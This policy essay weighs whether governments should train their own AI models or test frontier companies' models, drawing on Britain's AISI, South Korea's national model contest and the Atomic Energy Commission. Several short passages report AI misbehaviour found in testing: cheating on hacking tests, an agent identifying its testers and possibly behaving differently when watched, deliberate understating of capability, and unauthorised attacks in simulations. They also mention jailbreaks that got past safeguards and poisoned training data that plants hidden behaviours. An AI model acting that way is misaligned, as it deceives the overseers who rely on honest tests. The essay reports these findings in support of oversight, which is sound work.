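A regulator can get copies from a company's training run only if the company hands them over. Britain relies heavily on this kind of cooperation. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Britain's AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. AISI is also the closest thing to a trial of whether testing can replace building, because it grew out of a taskforce that the government set up to give Britain "sovereign" AI capability.

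### Britain changes its mind

On 24 April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. "Foundation model" was its term for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised "sovereign" national capabilities that would improve public services and make Britain a world leader in the technology. The money was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The announcement didn't promise that the government would train a model. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was already saying that the greatest capability the country could develop was in making such systems safe and reliable.

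Less than eight weeks later, the taskforce had a different priority. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, said a key focus for the coming months would be safety research before an international summit that Britain was hosting later that year. It mentioned public services, the main theme in April, only in passing. The government did not explain the change, but the announcement gives two likely reasons. Ministers needed evidence about AI's risks for the summit, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. By the end of the year, the government had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

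The British government moved from helping the country buy and use AI to finding out whether AI was dangerous. It did not abandon a half-built model to do so. Its experience can show how much a testing body learns, but not how much the government would have learned by building a model.

### Clark's plan for twenty people

In July 2023, after the new direction had been set, Anthropic's Jack Clark published *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* in a personal capacity. He advised the taskforce to test frontier models and ranked its possible jobs by importance.

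Above all, the taskforce needed to be able to send any prompt to any important model. It could then check claims by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind about their products, and find out whether people could seriously misuse models that anyone could download. Clark thought API access would be enough for about 90% of this work.

The next priority was better tests for misuse and for alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For misuse, Clark wanted the taskforce to focus on subjects that a government can judge better than a company can, for example because the government holds classified information. For alignment, one suggestion was to ask a model how it could break out of the closed environment it runs in, and check whether it answers accurately or deliberately understates its knowledge. Studies of AI's effects on society, six-monthly reports and ideas for regulation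 ranked lower, and grants ranked last.

Clark warned that testing is much harder than policymakers assume. Many of them believed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. If a taskforce tried hard to run such tests, even a report on how difficult it was would be useful to the government.

The plan needed only 15 to 20 people. Three engineers would write the software that runs the models, two would look after the computers, and one would maintain the tests. Five to ten researchers and subject experts would write new tests. The rest would be a leader, two project managers and someone to handle communications. Clark wanted more technical staff than government taskforces usually have, because officials without them "get brainwashed by technical industry actors".

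None of these people had to know how to train a model. Clark wrote that training was far more expensive and would push the team into the "speculative and barely documented side of AI".

The argument from cost is sound, at least for frontier models. The argument from poor documentation is weaker, because officials most need practice to learn the skills that are undocumented. Clark's point works better as a warning about time, since 20 people rediscovering undocumented methods would have done little testing. It is also less true now that Ai2 and the Swiss team have published detailed accounts of their training runs. Officials can read a good deal about training in these accounts, and could also start training a model more easily.

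Anthropic has an obvious interest in governments testing its models instead of building rivals to them. But Clark's stated worry was that companies would soon control their own regulators unless governments quickly developed the skill to check them. Clark also hoped for a "public option" for superintelligence, which meant giving the public, universities and governments more say over AI. Unlike the public option that Sanders and colleagues proposed, it did not involve a state-run model.

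### What AISI learned

The AI Security Institute (AISI) soon outgrew this plan. As of June 2026, it listed its resources as more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and more than 30 in total a year later (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

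AISI's budget is about $86 million a year, at $1.30 to the pound. Each year it spends more than the $72 million at the top of the earlier range for the computing needed to develop a model like Apertus. Testing therefore teaches more for less money than building a frontier model, which would cost billions, but it is doubtful that the same holds for a modest national model. Clark's version of testing would have cost only $6 million a year, assuming twenty people at $300,000 each, the figure used earlier for a research team.

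The money has bought knowledge that training a model doesn't provide. Ilott and Leung describe three testing methods. Automated tests use hundreds of questions to quickly gauge a model's abilities. Specialists in a threat, such as biological weapons, then try to get dangerous help from the model. In "uplift" studies, AISI gives the model to novices or computer science students and measures whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

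AISI has also learned how such tests can mislead. Its blog reports that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that the same model can look more capable when testers raise the limit. Before accepting that a model failed a dangerous task, a regulator who knows this can ask the company what limit it set. AISI also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In another experiment, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its human operators. An agent that can do that may also realise it is being tested and behave better than usual.

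Companies have also given the AI Security Institute (AISI) access that ordinary customers don't get. AISI runs its hacking tests with the companies' filters switched off to measure the most a model can do. Beaumont writes that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's refusals on almost any request.

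Some of what AISI knows about models comes from sources other than testing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI studied with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute how a small amount of corrupted training text can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. It has also examined the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and has helped to train small models of its own, as in the experiments on dangerous biology. In October 2026 it published its view of which practices frontier developers most urgently need.

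Clark thought a testing body could do without people who knew how to train models, but Britain's AISI hired some anyway, so nobody can tell from its record how well it would have done without them. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Somebody who left OpenAI in 2023 knows how it trained models then, but has to learn about later methods from new colleagues, published papers or whatever the companies choose to explain.

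AISI can pass what it learns to policymakers much more directly than the builders of SEA-LION or Apertus can. The institute is part of a government department, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI's findings inform policy and daily dealings with companies and national security bodies.

AISI isn't a regulator, however. Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. They expected the government to give AISI a basis in law, but in September 2026 it was still voluntary for companies to let it test their models.

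AISI could be tempted to go easy on companies to keep its access. Hiring from those companies adds to the risk. Hogarth also had to agree to sell his personal holdings in AI developers before chairing the taskforce. AISI doesn't seem to go easy on companies in its publications, though. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Outsiders can't know what AISI has decided to leave out, and Ilott and Leung say some results are too sensitive to publish.

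### The Lords ask for a sovereign model

In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee revived the idea of a sovereign model when it asked the government to explore acquiring one. The committee thought commissioning it from outside developers might work best. Lord Tarassenko, a professor of engineering at Oxford, objected that a sovereign model would be pointless.

Neither position settles much about how the government would gain expertise. If it had commissioned a model, the developers would have made the training decisions and kept most of what they learned, much as Arcee will with the American Genesis model. Tarassenko's objection is strong against a British model that has to compete with the companies' best, but weaker against one built only to teach officials.

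### Losing access in 2026

Two years later, the case for sovereignty looked much stronger. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone.

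AISI had been testing Fable 5 only three days before. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that the team had found a way around the model's safeguards within a few hours and was making "substantial progress" towards a universal one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this is believed to have prompted the order. If so, AISI's own testing helped cause the loss of access. But the order may have been based on a different weakness. Davies described getting harmful answers to single questions, while Anthropic described the US government's evidence as a narrow trick in which someone asks the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws.

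The order made no general exception for allied governments. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that Downing Street was seeking an exemption, with little success. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the most advanced AI had been cut off "for everyone in Britain". AISI's staff must therefore have lost Fable 5, unless they were among the few trusted partners that the Commerce Department later approved.

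The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day, but SC Magazine UK reported that only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

AISI's exclusion in September is better documented, and it happened without a legal order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and let similar American organisations test it, but not AISI. This was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Because AISI worked with several companies, it still had another model to test when Anthropic withheld one.

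The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published in late September. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". The British and American institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but it evidently did little to protect AISI's access.

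The US government reversed the request in October. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The US government also relies on agreements with companies. In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. But these companies are American, so Washington can order them to allow testing if they refuse a request. Britain could pass a law that kept a model off the British market until AISI had tested it. But if Washington forbade the test, the model would stay off the British market and AISI still couldn't test it.

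### Would a British model have helped?

In June, Narayan concluded that Britain needed "sovereign AI capability". The government had already set up a £500 million fund to back British AI developers.

A home-built model would have helped AISI little that month, because AISI needed to know what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do, and testing a different model wouldn't have shown that. The same was true in September, when the model AISI lacked was Mythos 5.1. If a British model had been as far behind as Apertus, testing it would also have revealed little about the hacking skills that had alarmed both governments.

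AISI's testers kept their skills while the American models were unavailable, just as staff who had built a government model would have. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 gave the testers plenty to work on.

British businesses that had built products on Fable 5, by contrast, needed a replacement. A national model could have been one, although an open-weight model running on British machines would usually have been better and cheaper. Their problem was dependence on foreign suppliers, which has little to do with oversight.

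A British model might also have given ministers something to bargain with, but one good enough for the Americans to want access to it would have cost billions. Ministers can also offer AISI's skill at testing, since it finds weaknesses that companies want to know about before attackers do. The October reversal suggests that bargaining can work, though it's unclear what persuaded the White House. Stan reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a recent summit hosted by King Charles.

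Grimm's *Getting frontier access* had made a similar case for testing bodies just before the June order. Grimm argued that European governments are more likely to get frontier models through institutes like AISI than to catch up by supporting their own companies. Even if three large governments together paid the French company Mistral $3 billion a year, it would have only 6% of Anthropic's revenue. Grimm saw AISI as a template for other countries, partly because it can hire foreigners and pay more than the rest of the civil service. Within days, the order showed that even the best-connected institute could lose its access overnight.

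Grimm argues more convincingly that officials who use only weak models, and so know AI as something that writes mediocre emails, will find it hard to take its cyber risks seriously. The European Commission was still using OpenAI's GPT-4o late in 2025, when much better models were available. A government that built its own model and required its staff to use it could leave them with the same impression of AI, even if the few people who trained the model understood AI better than before.

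Grimm also suggests that American companies could install their models on closed computer systems in Europe, and compares this to Britain's nuclear weapons, which Britain controls but needs American help to maintain. Such a system could physically keep running the model it already had after an order like June's. But an institute that tests models before release needs each new model, and the system would not receive those without Washington's consent.

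### Other ways to learn how models are made

AISI's troubles make it more important for a government to have some knowledge of training that doesn't depend on a foreign company's permission. Several ways of getting that knowledge cost less than building a national model, and they differ in who could cut off access.

| Route | What officials could learn about training | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
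| Testing companies' models | Little, unless the company explains its methods | The company or its government |
| Studying an open-weight model | How further training changes a finished model | Nobody, once they have downloaded it |
| Studying a fully open model | How each stage and each kind of text affected it | Nobody, though its makers may stop producing new ones |
| Secondment to a public team | How people make decisions while a run is going on | The host |
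| Working inside a frontier company | How the best models are made now | The company or its government |

Fully open models are the closest substitute for a government training its own model. Their developers often publish copies saved during training, so officials can take over a training run partway through instead of only reading about it.

Suppose a regulator wanted to know what a model learns from chemistry papers near the end of pretraining. Its staff could start from a saved copy of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and train it on the last 100 billion tokens twice, once with the papers and once with other text in their place. Each run would take

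6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about 22,000 GPU-hours and $43,000. The pair would cost $86,000, compared with about $2.75 million for one complete run. The staff would have to choose the replacement text, set the learning rate, watch the error and decide whether a strange result was a discovery or a bug, which is much of the work that advocates of building a model want governments to practise.

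Officials would miss the early decisions, such as how to design the model and what to put in most of its training text. The greater weakness is that few organisations make fully open models of this size. If Ai2 and the Swiss team stopped, the training methods officials could study would become more outdated each year. To help keep such models available, a government could give one of these teams money or computing time in return for places for its own staff.

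Secondments help only if the host can teach staff something new. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes also provided for transfers of experts. Those transfers can spread testing skills, but a tester who moves from one testing body to another won't see many training runs. AISI's staff would learn more about training from the Swiss team or Foreman's group at Argonne.

Neither a public team nor a fully open model can show officials how frontier companies work today. In late 2026, outside evaluators began to get a closer view. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In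 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that neither a tester nor a public builder can, such as what the company tried and abandoned, and why. In the earlier dispute about dangerous biology, the evaluator might be able to look up whether the developer had ever trained a model without the disputed text. If a government wants to judge frontier companies, its staff would probably learn more from a few months in this role than from several years of building a model like Apertus.

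Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority and have the law behind them, METR's staff have access only because the companies allow it. They also work for a private organisation that may not be free to tell a regulator everything it has seen. A government could get some of the benefit by later hiring people who had done this work, but it would learn more, and sooner, if the law let it send its own officials.

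Only the government of the company's home country could easily insist on that. Britain could ask to place an official at Anthropic, and Anthropic might well agree. But the June order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a British official working there would have lost access on the same day as the testers in London.

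## Do public model programmes turn into capability races?

The June order gave governments outside the United States a new reason to want their own frontier models. It also made more serious an old objection to public models, that a state may set up a programme to understand AI and find a few years later that it is paying for an attempt to catch up with Anthropic. This shift away from a programme's stated purpose is called mission drift.

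### How a programme would drift

Suppose a government funds an institute to train models and explain them to its regulators. Members of parliament can't easily tell whether the regulators' understanding has improved, but they can look up the institute's model in a public ranking. If it comes fortieth, they will ask what the money was for. To defend next year's budget, the director promises a better score. That requires a larger training run, which uses computing time meant for experiments. The researchers who wanted to run those experiments leave, and the institute replaces them with engineers who know how to raise scores.

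A public model can crowd out an institute's research even if nobody decides to abandon the research. Suppose an institute has 10 million GPU-hours a year and uses 3 million on its public model, leaving 7 million for experiments. If keeping its place in the rankings takes twice as much computing each year, and its computing budget grows by a quarter each year, it will have 6.5 million hours left for experiments in the second year and 3.6 million in the third. In the fourth year the model will need more than the whole budget. These figures are invented, but any institute will eventually run out of computing for experiments if it tries to keep its rank against companies whose spending grows much faster than its own.

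Competition also affects what a team will admit. The Swiss team reported that it lost 300 billion tokens of training to a failed switch to 8-bit numbers. A team that expects judges to rank it in six months has a reason to hide such a failure, although a regulator could learn more from the failure than from the team's score.

Other governments can also push a programme into a race. A rival can't easily tell whether an institute is buying 10,000 chips to study AI or to gain an advantage, and may assume the latter. Governments do watch each other's plans. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026), in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Korea's AI Action Plan"), sets the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, and cites the American and Chinese plans of July 2025 in its opening argument for a national effort. But these are reactions to the two leading powers. There is no sign that any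 state has sped up because of Apertus or SEA-LION, and states have little reason to speed up in response to a model two years behind the best. The danger is greater for a public model that comes close to the frontier.

### South Korea holds a contest

South Korea has the clearest example of a public programme built around rankings. Its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a national model project in June 2025. The project's target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research (Choi, 2025, *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*). The teams had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry planned to eliminate teams through evaluations every six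 months (Asia Business Daily, *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*). LG's team set itself a target of more than 100% of the leading models' performance.

The contest shows how rankings and elimination affect a well-funded public programme. It can't show whether such a programme would drift away from oversight, because it aimed at capability from the start.

By the second evaluation, in August 2026, Naver Cloud and NC AI were no longer taking part, and the start-up Motif Technologies had joined. The table takes model sizes from Seo (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지* ("From 750 billion parameters to a million tokens"), and final totals from Lee Seung-hyun (2026), *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* ("Is Motif's objection valid?"). The ranking company Artificial Analysis publishes the index.

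| Team | Parameters | Parameters used for each token | Score on the index | Ministry's total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had by far the highest score on the index. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, while a government agency's own tests counted for 15, experts' scores for 35 and users' scores for 25 (Ahn 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, "120 billion won of GPUs for three national AI teams"). The ministry said Motif had done worse on usability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

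So rankings alone did not decide the contest, which counts against the simplest version of the drift argument, but the result was close. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth 4 points in the final total, while LG led by 7.2 points in the other categories combined. On the same assumption, Motif would have beaten LG if the index had counted for more than about 37 points and the other categories had been scaled down to fit.

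Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, thinks that weight is too high. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* ("How should the third round work?") (Seo, 2026) quotes Lee's advice to use such an index as a pass mark or give it 20–30% of the total. Lee thinks a higher weight would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. This describes drift well, even for a programme that wants capability, because a model tuned to somebody else's test may be no better at the work that Korean factories and ministries need. Some people complained about tuning in the second round, but when the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, the company found no evidence that any team's model had systematically memorised the tests.

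### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

A more basic problem was that the frontier kept advancing. Choi Kyoung-jin, also of Gachon University, said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government now accepts that rapid progress elsewhere, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos, has put the original goal further out of reach.

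The ministry announced a second, much larger project to build a frontier model, when it could have lowered its goal. It also kept the existing contest but turned it towards models for particular industries. The ministry earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) for the new project, including 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The contest's two winners were due to get 1,000 chips each. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the companies in the contest had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take this kind of project. The companies may well be right, but they were also likely to receive some of the money.

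The total may be far higher. At a parliamentary audit in October, an opposition lawmaker put it at 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private investment, or about $12 billion in total, according to Seo (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"* ("Frontier AI was not the president's order"). On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI. Of this, 4.6 trillion is for computing, data and people to develop a top-tier national model, according to Kim (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* ("The government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI"). The ministry expects to name the contest's two winners in February and start the frontier project in March.

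Even this spending won't bring equality with the American companies. Vice Minister Ryu told reporters on 2 October that aiming for equality was unrealistic, and he hopes to come close to China's best open models instead (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*, "Vice Minister Ryu: the national model project will continue"). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $12 billion would cover less than four months of its computing.

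The new project will also be harder to stop than the old one. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at the audit that the project's failure could have serious effects on the whole economy. The government plans to buy shares in any company that does the work, so that the public gets a return. That would give the government the same conflict of interest that Sanders and Schneier saw in the American plan for a federal stake.

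### Where was the oversight?

The contest's published scoring has no separate category for safety or for teaching officials. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, had tested 42 models by August 2026. But it had not tested any of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), and the country had no legal channel for doing so.

That is a strange gap for models the state was paying for. All four teams in the second round published their parameters, and nobody can withdraw those once people have downloaded them. Without a new law, the ministry could have required teams to give the Safety Institute two weeks with their models before release as a condition of receiving the chips.

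The ministry says in its defence that few governments publish test results for commercial models. Its first published evaluation, in December 2025, covered a model from Kakao, which wasn't one of the five teams chosen that August. MLex reports in *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) that the aim was to strengthen the country's ability to test advanced systems. Overseers need that expertise, and the state gained it by testing a company's model. Yet the ministry presented the result partly as a win over foreign rivals, announcing that Kakao's model had scored higher on safety than models from Meta and Mistral.

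The Safety Institute has mixed duties too. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes an organisation that evaluates risks and also helps Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad. The Safety Institute belongs to ETRI, a large government-funded research institute that was a member of NC AI's team in the contest. For a while, ETRI therefore housed both people who trained a national model and people who tested models for danger. The builders could easily have shared what they knew with the testers. But if the ministry had asked the testers to judge the contestants, they would have had to assess their own employer's work.

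### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff into a separate branch, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

By the early 1970s critics were accusing the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of lax rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of power stations. In 1971 a federal court ruled that its licensing procedures made a mockery of a new environmental law. The AEC's handling of research is the closest parallel to AI. The division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research, and it gave priority to a new type of reactor over the safety of the ones that companies were already building. In 1972 the AEC held hearings on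 emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its water. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories, who understood the danger best, testified that they had doubts about the rules. Their funding depended on officials who wanted the reactors built.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development and the laboratories.

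After the split, the regulator could still learn by experiment. The Act gave the NRC a research office, and the NRC paid for tests at a small reactor in Idaho, where engineers deliberately let the cooling water escape to see what would happen. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with more than 3,000 in a large power station, and supplied no electricity. A group of OECD countries later shared the cost of further tests.

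A regulator that trains small models to learn how large ones go wrong would be doing something similar. The AEC's history is a warning about promotion. It applies to a ministry that both invests in a national model and supervises AI safety, but much less to a team whose models nobody sells or uses.

The comparison is imperfect in other ways too. The AEC could refuse a company permission to run a reactor, whereas South Korea's Safety Institute and Britain's AISI can't keep a model off the market, so companies have less reason to pressure them. On the other hand, a model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it, unlike a badly designed reactor, which a regulator can shut down. Separation didn't solve every problem either. Critics have often accused the NRC of being too close to the industry, even though it has no reactors to promote.

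### Programmes that didn't race

Most public programmes have moved away from capability races. SEA-LION stopped training from scratch and cut the size of its models when users complained about running costs. Britain moved from acquiring AI to testing it, and the Genesis Mission has left a company to train its large language model. Norway's National Library trained 17 models to answer one question about copyright, then used the answer to negotiate a contract. When Britain returned to sovereign AI, it backed companies, for example with the start-up prizes in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

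These cases show that public model programmes don't inevitably turn into capability races, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because hardly any of the programmes could have afforded to race. South Korea had the money and the ambition, and it joined the race. There are too few cases to tell whether money or ambition mattered more.

Switzerland is the most informative case. It had a large supercomputer and could have used more of it to raise benchmark scores, but the developers built version 1.5 of Apertus on the existing model instead of training a bigger one. The Swiss disagreement over computing time for version 2.0 is still a warning sign, because a programme begins to drift towards a capability race when its model takes machine time from other research.

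### Building one together

If no single middle power can afford a frontier model, several might build one together. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that countries like Canada should act jointly, and said they were cooperating on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The June order made joint ownership more urgent, because Washington couldn't switch off a jointly owned model by writing to Anthropic.

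Ryu's reasoning about Korean companies also applies to countries. The ministry concluded that it couldn't close the gap by dividing chips among competing teams and had to concentrate them. Five countries building five national models would spread their chips and engineers thin too. One joint model might also reduce racing among the five, and each member could insist on placing its own officials inside the project. For oversight, placing officials there is the best argument for a joint model, because a British inspector at a joint laboratory wouldn't need an American company's permission to be there.

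Europe's nearest attempt is a €125 million challenge run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. It has chosen ten teams from five countries to build laboratories that can compete with the United States and China over the coming decade (SPRIND, 2026). Each team can get up to €26.5 million, but the fund is too small to pay all ten that much, so the agency presumably expects to drop some of them, as South Korea did. The whole fund is about 4% of what the Korean government set aside for its frontier project.

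The first argument against a joint model is its cost. If spending $12 billion gives a country only a chance of approaching China's open models, then three or four countries spending as much as South Korea would still struggle to keep up with one American company, and they would have to spend that much every year. They would also go on buying American chips, so the project would only replace dependence on Anthropic with dependence on Nvidia, and Washington can restrict chip exports as easily as access to models. Members would argue about where to put the data centre and who could use the model first. Lockwood's complaint that government is slow because it works by consensus would apply even more to a project that needs several governments to agree.

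A joint project also alarms rivals more than any national one. Washington or Beijing would have good reason to treat a frontier model backed by half a dozen states as a strategic threat, even if its charter described it as a research project. Grimm's alternative, bargaining for access through testing institutes, is cheaper and doesn't provoke rivals, but the events of June and September showed that this access can easily be lost.

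Governments could share a smaller project. Testing one claim about training data would take six training runs the size of Apertus's. Together they would cost $72 million to $108 million, which is too much for most regulators. MLex reports that the international network of bodies that test AI has ten members, including South Korea, Britain and the United States. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $7 million to $11 million. The models would be far too weak to cause concern.

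### Which safeguards would hold?

A government that wants to train models without joining a race could set limits in advance, most obviously on size. A cap on training operations is better than one on parameters, because a model with more parameters may use fewer of them for each token. LG's model has nearly eleven times as many parameters as Apertus but uses about half as many per token. The cap should apply to each training run, not to the total budget, so that extra money pays for more experiments instead of a bigger model. A limit of 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Ai2 used for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, would allow runs of about $2.25 million each, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

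A cap on computing has three weaknesses. Better methods keep getting more out of the same computing, as the gap between Kimi K2.5 and Apertus showed. A team can also get round the cap by starting from a company's model, as SEA-LION does, and climb the rankings with a few thousand GPU-hours. Finally, the minister who set the cap can raise it. South Korea went from 1,000 chips to 10,000 in little more than a year.

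A ban on deployment addresses the motive to race instead. If the public can't use a model, nobody will compare it with ChatGPT, and the ministry has no customers to please and no product to protect when it writes safety rules. The Idaho reactor worked this way. However, a programme with no visible product is politically easy to cut. The ban also has to cover entering the model in public rankings, because the director would soon have to explain a low position. The team could still publish its data, code and harmless models after an experiment, so that other researchers could check the work.

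Published research aims would give such a programme results to show other than a more capable model. Norway's programme had a question, a six-month deadline and an answer that both sides used in a negotiation, so anyone could see when it had finished. A general promise to "understand frontier AI" would not help, since the team can always say that it needs a larger model to understand more. The programme would be more likely to keep to its aims if the regulator had to put each question in writing before the team got its computing time, and if the next year's funding depended on whether the team had answered it.

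Separate agencies are the safeguard with the longest record. The AEC's history suggests putting the experimenters beside the regulator and keeping both away from the ministry that promotes the industry. This would avoid the problem raised earlier, that regulators separated from builders would miss most of what the builders had learned. Moving people into another branch isn't enough if the promoters still control the research budget, as they did at the AEC. In South Korea, this division would mean taking the Safety Institute out of ETRI, dropping its duty to help companies compete, and giving it its own chips. A thousand chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million), which is what the ministry is already spending on each of the three teams left in its contest.
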